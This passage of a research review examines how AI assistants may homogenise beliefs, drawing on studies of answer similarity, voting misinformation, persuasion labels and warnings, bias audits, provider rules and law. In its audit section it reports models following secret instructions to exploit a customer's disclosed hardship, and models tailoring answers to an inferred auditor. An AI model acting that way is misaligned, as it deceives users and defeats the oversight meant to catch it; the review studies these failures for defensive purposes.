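Real assistants do change, partly because providers train them on what people write and how they rate answers. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled how this could affect beliefs. In their model, people repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with errors. An AI combines their current beliefs with its own measurements and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

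The outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives each person's belief (λ₁) and how much weight each person gives the AI's (λ₂). A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With *N* − 1 people and one AI, beliefs converge on the truth if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, they almost certainly never do. Each repetition of old evidence has less influence than the last if the product is below 1, and more if it is above 1, in which case the repetitions eventually outweigh any new measurements.

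With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 to cross the threshold. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because an AI that gives each of 100 people a weight of 0.1 gives them ten times as much weight together as one fully trusted source. If the AI treated all of its users together as a single source, λ₁ would be 1/100, and people would have to give the AI's stated confidence more than full weight to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also mention factors that the model leaves out, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion.

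The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each of which began with an opinion based on a Reddit forum. In every round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the opinions varied at first but ended up clustered near one extreme. The researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows how such a loop can develop but is weak evidence of how people would respond.

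In Batista and Griffiths's formal analysis, by contrast, people's beliefs diverge because the assistant fits its evidence to each user instead of giving everyone the same message. Real assistants do both to some extent, so their effect on beliefs depends partly on how similar their answers to different users are in practice.

### How similar AI answers are

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 language models for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the replies for trees, and "hammer" was equally dominant for tools. When the models could pick any word, they picked "serendipity" 46% of the time. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the replies in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category.

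The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them, although people also tend to name obvious examples first. "Oak" was just as common when models could answer freely, so the one-word rule doesn't explain the result. Models that didn't give the most popular answer mostly gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments they named other than ketchup were mustard. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist from one release to the next. Claude models did too, until the fifth generation reversed the trend.

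A model's habit of repeating the same example, such as "oak" for a tree, does not harm anyone's beliefs. The habit would matter more if millions of people asked for a charity to support or a first book about economics, although a model may choose more carefully when it recommends something than when it gives an example.

Some of the best-known evidence of similarity is weaker than it first appeared. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and reported that the results fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 15 newer models. About 80% of the responses compared time to a river, but only 14% mentioned a weaver, fewer than mentioned a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer comparisons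 also appeared, including a glacier and a candle. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object more generally to how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. A program turned each response into a list of numbers, compared the lists, and gave each pair a score, with 0.8 or more counting as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas scored above 0.8. Two answers can therefore score as similar mainly because they are about the same subject. Some of the similarity is still real, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also increased the variety of answers just by changing the prompt, so users may be able to get more varied suggestions from existing models.

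Metaphors are also a poor guide to how assistants explain the world. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied factual claims instead. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If *p* is the share of claims in a group, their measure of diversity is

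exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

This measure gives the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the model's actual claims. A model that made 1,000 different claims equally often would score 1,000. If it made the same 1,000 claims but mostly repeated a few of them, it would score much lower.

In most model families, the diversity of claims rose between late 2022 and 2025, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. But even GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average diversity score of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 Google results on each topic. Models produced more varied claims when they could draw on web pages. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more. For five of the eight countries tested, the models' claims on country-specific topics reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language version.

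Few people who search the web read 40 pages, and everyone who types the same words sees much the same first three. The score also counts false claims as much as true ones, so losing some of the web's extra variety may do no harm. But Wright and colleagues searched for each topic in only one way, and they think their method understates how varied search results are.

Their finding that diversity is rising and Parikh's finding can both be true. Wright and colleagues measured how many different claims one model makes across many long answers, while Parikh measured how often different models make the same first choice. A newer model could include more facts in an essay about trees and still name the oak when asked for only one tree. Someone who wants a single recommendation may therefore get the most common answer, even from a model that can give many others in a long answer.

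Neither measure shows which ideas disappear, so Peter and colleagues compared eight families of open models before and after post-training. They asked each model for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each. Post-trained models mentioned renewable energy much more often and political or economic change much less. On poverty and homelessness, they mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often and reform of landlords and pensions less.

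In the largest change Peter and colleagues report, renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear, but this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a model had mentioned it in 20% of answers before post-training, the same ratio would raise that to about 92%, which is less than five times as often. The prompts also explain some of the change. The researchers asked for a "concrete" approach in one sentence, and post-training teaches models to follow such instructions, so vague calls for social transformation would become rarer. Answers that become rarer can also become common again. For example, nuclear power became less common in the post-trained open models but was much more common in newer commercial ones.

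### Knowledge collapse and human writing

In *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025), Andrew Peterson argues that narrow AI outputs could eventually shrink what people know. Peter and colleagues quote his definition of knowledge collapse as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. They explain that AI makes common views so easy to find that libraries and other sources of rarer views seem like more trouble. People use those sources less and become less likely to come across unusual views. Later models then train partly on text that earlier ones wrote, which can narrow the range further, even if no AI system says anything false.

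The argument depends on two assumptions, that AI outputs are less varied than the sources they replace and that people stop using those sources. Wright and colleagues' findings support the first, although the gap has been narrowing in most model families. The second is less certain, because most people who get news from chatbots also use other sources. However, search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so people may lose some of the variety of ordinary search without choosing to. If AI-written pages fill the web, models that search it will also have less variety to draw on.

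In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research from several fields and argue more broadly that people who adopt a language model's phrasing in emails, essays and school assignments may begin to think more alike. A language model learns to predict likely words, so it tends to produce common expressions and ways of reasoning. What is common in its training data reflects English speakers and wealthier people more than others. They cite studies that found that writing styles became less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, and that college application essays sounded more alike when AI wrote them. Even people who don't use AI could be affected, since people tend to match the tone of those they write to.

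Parikh also cites a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which writers who had help from GPT-4 produced better stories, but ones that were more alike. Similar writing is weak evidence of similar beliefs, since two scientists who polish their English with the same assistant can still disagree completely about how to interpret their data. Slanted writing assistants have shifted people's opinions in experiments, which suggests that writing can affect belief, but most assistants that tidy up emails don't promote a position.

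Qiu and colleagues tested whether the ideas people type to AI become less varied. They analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year with ChatGPT models on a public website. They picked out ideas related to morality, politics or religion from the users' messages and measured how varied these were. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three points where they could compare an older version of a model with its replacement. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

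A sharp change on the date of a model update is better evidence of the model's influence than a gradual trend, because most other influences change slowly. But an update also changes what a model is good at, so people may bring it different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why variety fell. Users' messages may also reveal little about their beliefs. A student who asks for an essay against the death penalty because it was assigned may not hold that view.

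### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

Voting rules are a good test of shared errors because a registration deadline is either right or wrong. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reported on a test of seven AI services that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran before the US midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled someone into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

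On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

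Gardner concludes that which service a voter asks matters more than which question she asks. This is some evidence that the services make different mistakes, because we would expect the question to matter more if every service had failed on the same few difficult ones. We can't tell from the error rates alone how far their mistakes overlap. If ChatGPT and Copilot erred independently, both would be wrong on about 2.5% of questions, and a voter who checked a wrong answer from ChatGPT against Copilot would get the right one three times in four. If Copilot were wrong wherever ChatGPT was, both would be wrong on 10% of questions, and checking would never correct ChatGPT's mistakes.

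Advice from different services probably overlaps somewhat, partly because they read the same websites. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited inaccurate websites, some of which also appeared to be AI-generated. Chatbots that rely on the same inaccurate page will repeat the same mistake, much as Gemini and Copilot both repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. In Gardner's data, local and regional news made up 17% of citations and national news 10.8%, so the services don't all depend on a handful of pages, though there may be only one page to cite on a minor local race.

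A service can also fail one group of voters more often than others. The services gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A family that asked in Spanish could be left without an answer that neighbours who asked in English received.

For premise 5, the consistency of a single service's answers matters even more than overlap between companies. If a service tells every voter in a state the same wrong deadline, those who rely on it share the error even if all its competitors are right. But chatbots don't always answer the same question in the same way, so a service may sometimes give one person the right date and the next person the wrong one. That would still mislead some voters, but others in the same family or street could correct them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask each service the same question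 many times and publish how often it gave the same wrong answer.

### Whether beliefs themselves converge

Similar answers make beliefs more alike only if people adopt them. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets three conditions for this: an AI system's answer has to help cause the belief, the person has to reason from it or act on it, and the belief has to last and guide later decisions. In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge who might otherwise have shopped at Aldi asks an AI which supermarket to use, and it suggests Waitrose, which is known as upmarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually identifies with a "posh" crowd.

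That account is conceptual, and studies of AI outputs don't test any of its three conditions. Persuasion experiments test whether an AI's answer can cause a belief, and some have followed people for weeks or months. But they mostly report changes in average opinion, which can shift without opinions becoming more alike. For example, if an AI moves everyone 10 points in the same direction, people still disagree as much as before.

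Beliefs converge if the people furthest from the AI's position move toward it the most. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that, with their most persuasive AI, people who initially disagreed moved much further than the average person. An AI that argued one side of a question to a whole population would therefore probably narrow the range of opinion. Ordinary assistants seldom do that, and people rarely ask them for political advice. Qiu and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which working with AI reduced the variety of people's opinions or strengthened their biases, but note that the tasks were often artificial, such as sorting images into two categories.

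None of the large studies of AI outputs or messages measured whether a population's beliefs had become more alike. A direct test would randomly assign some groups of friends to use the same assistant for several months, others to use assistants from different companies, and others to use none. Researchers would ask everyone the same questions at the start and the end, some with known answers and some that depend on values. On the factual questions, they should also record which wrong answers people give, since a group could become more accurate on average while its members became more likely to make the same mistake.

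Experiments should include whole groups because friends could spread an assistant's errors or correct them. People seem fairly reluctant to pass on a conspiracy theory that an AI has argued for, but they may be less hesitant to repeat a voting deadline it gave them. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that changes chatbots' answers, which would let outside researchers control what each group sees. A cheaper first step would be to reanalyze existing persuasion experiments, which have ratings from before and after each conversation, to check whether opinions became less spread out as the average shifted.

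## Safeguards that have been tested

The argument that AI advisers expose people to manipulation needs all of its first four premises, so a safeguard only has to weaken one of them. Labels and warnings weaken premise 3 by making users less ready to accept what an AI system says. Audits, provider rules and laws weaken premise 4 by making a slant easier to detect or by penalizing it. Consulting other advisers weakens premise 2, because the assistant is no longer the user's only source. It also weakens premise 5 if those advisers make different mistakes.

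### Labels

The simplest form of labeling is to tell people that an AI wrote what they are reading. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written persuasive message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

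The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed that shift by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. The study's two weaknesses are that the label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust, and that the data come from 2024, when people knew less about AI.

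*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a plainer label on a live chatbot. In the study, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and hide that aim. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label. A mother who opens an assistant on her phone would also learn almost nothing new from it.

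A third group saw the label and also the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its aim. This cut the shift to 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and thought the campaign's methods less acceptable, so disclosure might also deter campaigns that value their reputation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) similarly found that people in the United States and the United Kingdom disapproved more of campaign outreach when it was openly persuasive and when a machine conducted it. A health department that used a chatbot to promote vaccination might meet the same disapproval as a dishonest campaign. The dishonest campaign could also easily evade disclosure by lying about its instructions.

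Labels work better on images than on written arguments. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A likely reason is that a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Labels on text can even backfire. In a 2026 study by Lin and Zhang in the *Journal of Science Communication*, 433 people in China rated AI-written health posts, half of them false. Labelling the posts as AI-generated made the true ones less credible and the false ones more credible.

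### Warnings, and what they do to accurate answers

Warning people about AI persuasion doesn't require help from whoever runs the chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short paragraph before a conversation with an AI, explaining that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate and that the model may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the AI argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions, nearly always against the participant's initial view.

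The warnings reduced the change in opinion by an estimated 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take had no clear additional benefit. The size of the reduction is less certain than the percentage suggests, because the warnings removed only about 2.1 of the roughly 8.4 points that opinions moved without a warning, or a quarter. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the warning probably removed a larger share in the housing experiment, where there was less persuasion to begin with. Some of the 8.4 points may also be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale, which no warning could prevent.

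Average trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. This is encouraging, but people can trust AI as much as before and still resist a particular true claim. Orchinik and Rand leave the study of persuasion for good ends to later research.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT is less persuasive when people are told it is biased against their party. Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources sympathetic to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician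 from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among people who had read nothing about bias, and by 0.86 points among those who had read the strongest message, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. General trust in chatbots also fell slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations. A milder notice, which said that AI systems have biases that their makers try to correct, reduced persuasion less than the partisan messages did.

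At least one kind of warning makes people resist accurate answers. Whether such a warning is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose 1,000 parents would each adopt an assistant's answer, and 5% of the answers are false. A warning that halved acceptance of all answers would protect 25 parents from a false belief and keep 475 from a true one. The warning would make more sense for a chatbot that someone had deliberately slanted. Researchers could test whether a warning helps people tell true answers from false ones by giving it to people whose AI gives accurate answers and to people whose AI gives deliberately false ones, then comparing how much each group resists.

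Warnings also don't work everywhere. They failed to protect people from slanted writing suggestions, and they did little in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22% of the time with the search engine and 61% of the time when the chatbot promoted those books. Warning people and adding "Sponsored" labels reduced this only to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the political experiments, people who knew about the bias or the aim argued back more. People have less to argue with when an assistant completes a sentence or recommends a novel, and a sponsored novel may still be good.

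### Asking the same questions every day

Outsiders can check a chatbot for a new slant by asking it the same questions at regular intervals. They have to ask each question more than once on the same day to learn how much the answers vary by chance. A later change is evidence of a new slant only if it is larger than that variation.

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations from three companies rate 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms twice a day for 30 days before the US midterms. Each configuration scored the actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Two runs on the same day typically differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Three changes in the services stood out from this variation.

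| Service | When in 2026 | What changed | What a user could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Longer comments, and reforms rated less effective and less contested | A different answer if they asked for its knowledge cutoff |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Milder scores and much lower confidence | A renamed option, and a missing one the next day |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days in September | Scores closer to zero and more expressions of doubt | Nothing in the interface |

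None of these changes looks like an attempt to favour a party, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the last one. They show that a cheap, regular test can detect changes that most users would miss. But the test only detects changes, so it would miss a slant that was present from the first day.

An audit can also mislead if it ignores how a model's answers change with the user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 politically divisive survey questions to six models. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. The models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic when asked who was probably posing such questions,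 so a standard audit may measure how a chatbot answers auditors.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which simulated users first revealed their politics through small talk. The newer of two Grok releases no longer moved towards liberal users' views on abortion but still moved towards conservative users' views. Comparing average positions would have missed this change, because the two releases' averages were about the same.

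Many auditors also test the wrong product, sending questions through the interface for software developers because it is faster than typing into a chat window. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions both ways to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

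Memory is a harder problem. Vasilyev used fresh temporary chats, and Wang and colleagues switched off memory and personalisation, so that an account's history could not affect the answers. This makes the results comparable, but the tests then can't show how an assistant the mother has used for a year differs from one she has just started using. Auditors could invent users with long histories, but they would need a great many. If a slant depended on a combination of ten yes-or-no facts about a person, there would be 1,024 kinds of user to imitate, and asking 40 questions two times for each kind would take about 82,000 conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that a chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation, so even a well-chosen fake user could stop before the change appears.

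Real users could instead donate their conversations, though they would give up some privacy. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how much an auditor could learn from a conversation alone. In one example, a simulated airline customer said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund every time until the researchers secretly told it to promote the voucher. It then cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

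Of the 15 models tested, 14 followed such hidden goals, while GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever did. Software trained on examples detected with 79% accuracy whether a reply exploited something the customer had disclosed. It was much worse at distinguishing sales pitches the business had ordered from those the model had produced unprompted. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, it scored 53% when the business had told the model to hide its goal. Training it on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%. An auditor may therefore be able to show that an assistant took advantage of someone, but not yet who was responsible.

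### Second opinions

Vasilyev advises people to check an important judgement with more than one chatbot and on more than one day. This would have helped someone who asked Claude Opus 5 during its five unusual days, but it would seldom have produced a different verdict. When two of the five configurations judged the same presidential action on the same day, one called it beneficial and the other harmful in only about 4% of cases. Three of the five were versions of Claude, and Vasilyev points out that models trained on similar data may share errors.

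Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are more independent. Suppose two assistants each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If they err independently, an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. That falls to 94% if the second repeats the first on half of all questions, and to 90% if it always does, in which case the user becomes more confident without getting a more accurate answer. Second opinions therefore help most against a slant or fault in one company's product, and least against a mistake that many models picked up from the same websites. Another chatbot also can't supply facts the mother leaves out of her question, such as her son's course of steroids, but her sister may remember them.

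### What the providers promise

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes rules for its models in its constitution. The two documents agree on most of the points relevant to this topic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | The model should take an objective point of view and represent the significant perspectives on contested questions | Claude should treat people across the political spectrum fairly and by default keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself |
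| Independent judgement | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own | Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and help people reason for themselves |
| Dependence | The model should support users' ties to other people and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance | Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should help people who lean on it emotionally to find other support too |
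| Test of neutrality | About 500 prompts, each written with five different slants, with answers graded for bias | Pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions |

Anthropic's document also addresses premise 5. It says that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Timoneda notes that both companies' neutrality tests consist of single exchanges. In longer conversations, he found behaviour that is hard to reconcile with the rules. On abortion, OpenAI's system moved towards the user's view with every kind of user. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't adopt their views. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems he tested kept their positions whoever was asking.

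Written rules also haven't produced steady improvement. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored models on how consistent their tone and helpfulness were across politically opposed requests. OpenAI's score fell from 65% for GPT-5 to 43% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's rose from 44% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 52% for Opus 4.7.

Providers have effective tools when they choose to use them. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less able to promote conspiracy theories. In a Hoover Institution study, members of the public made 180,126 comparisons of AI answers and perceived less slant when the AI had been instructed to be neutral. But a provider can remove such instructions as easily as it can add them.

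Dependence is harder to test than neutrality, because it may take weeks to develop. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Such tests can detect replies that encourage reliance, but finding out whether users become dependent requires following them over time. Banning obviously clingy replies might not be enough, since moderate warmth, close to that of ordinary assistants, produced the most attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

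### What the law reaches

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. A label of this kind made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest requiring chatbots to disclose their persuasive aims in a form that authorities can audit. This would borrow from EU rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and explain any targeting.

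Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, goes further by banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

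The ban therefore covers changes to beliefs only when they lead to harmful decisions. If a provider had its assistant deceive the mother about the MMR vaccine and she refused it for her son, Article 5 could apply, because he could catch measles and harm to another person counts. If the assistant covertly made her a little more hostile to a basic income, it would be hard to identify either a decision or a significant harm. That would still be hard if the assistant influenced ten million people in this way, although the combined effect might decide an election.

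California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and is mostly about disclosure and self-harm. Operators must tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. They must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users at risk to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material for these users. People injured by a violation can sue.

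An early draft of the law would also have restricted rewards designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The law does not limit what a companion may persuade an adult to believe. A companion could praise one candidate every evening for a year and still comply, as long as the user knew it was an AI.

Article 5 covers some manipulation but is hard to enforce. An authority would have to establish what technique a system used and what the user would otherwise have decided, and it can rarely learn either from a single conversation. But unlike an outside auditor, it can demand documents from the company, which may include instructions to the system that the user never saw.
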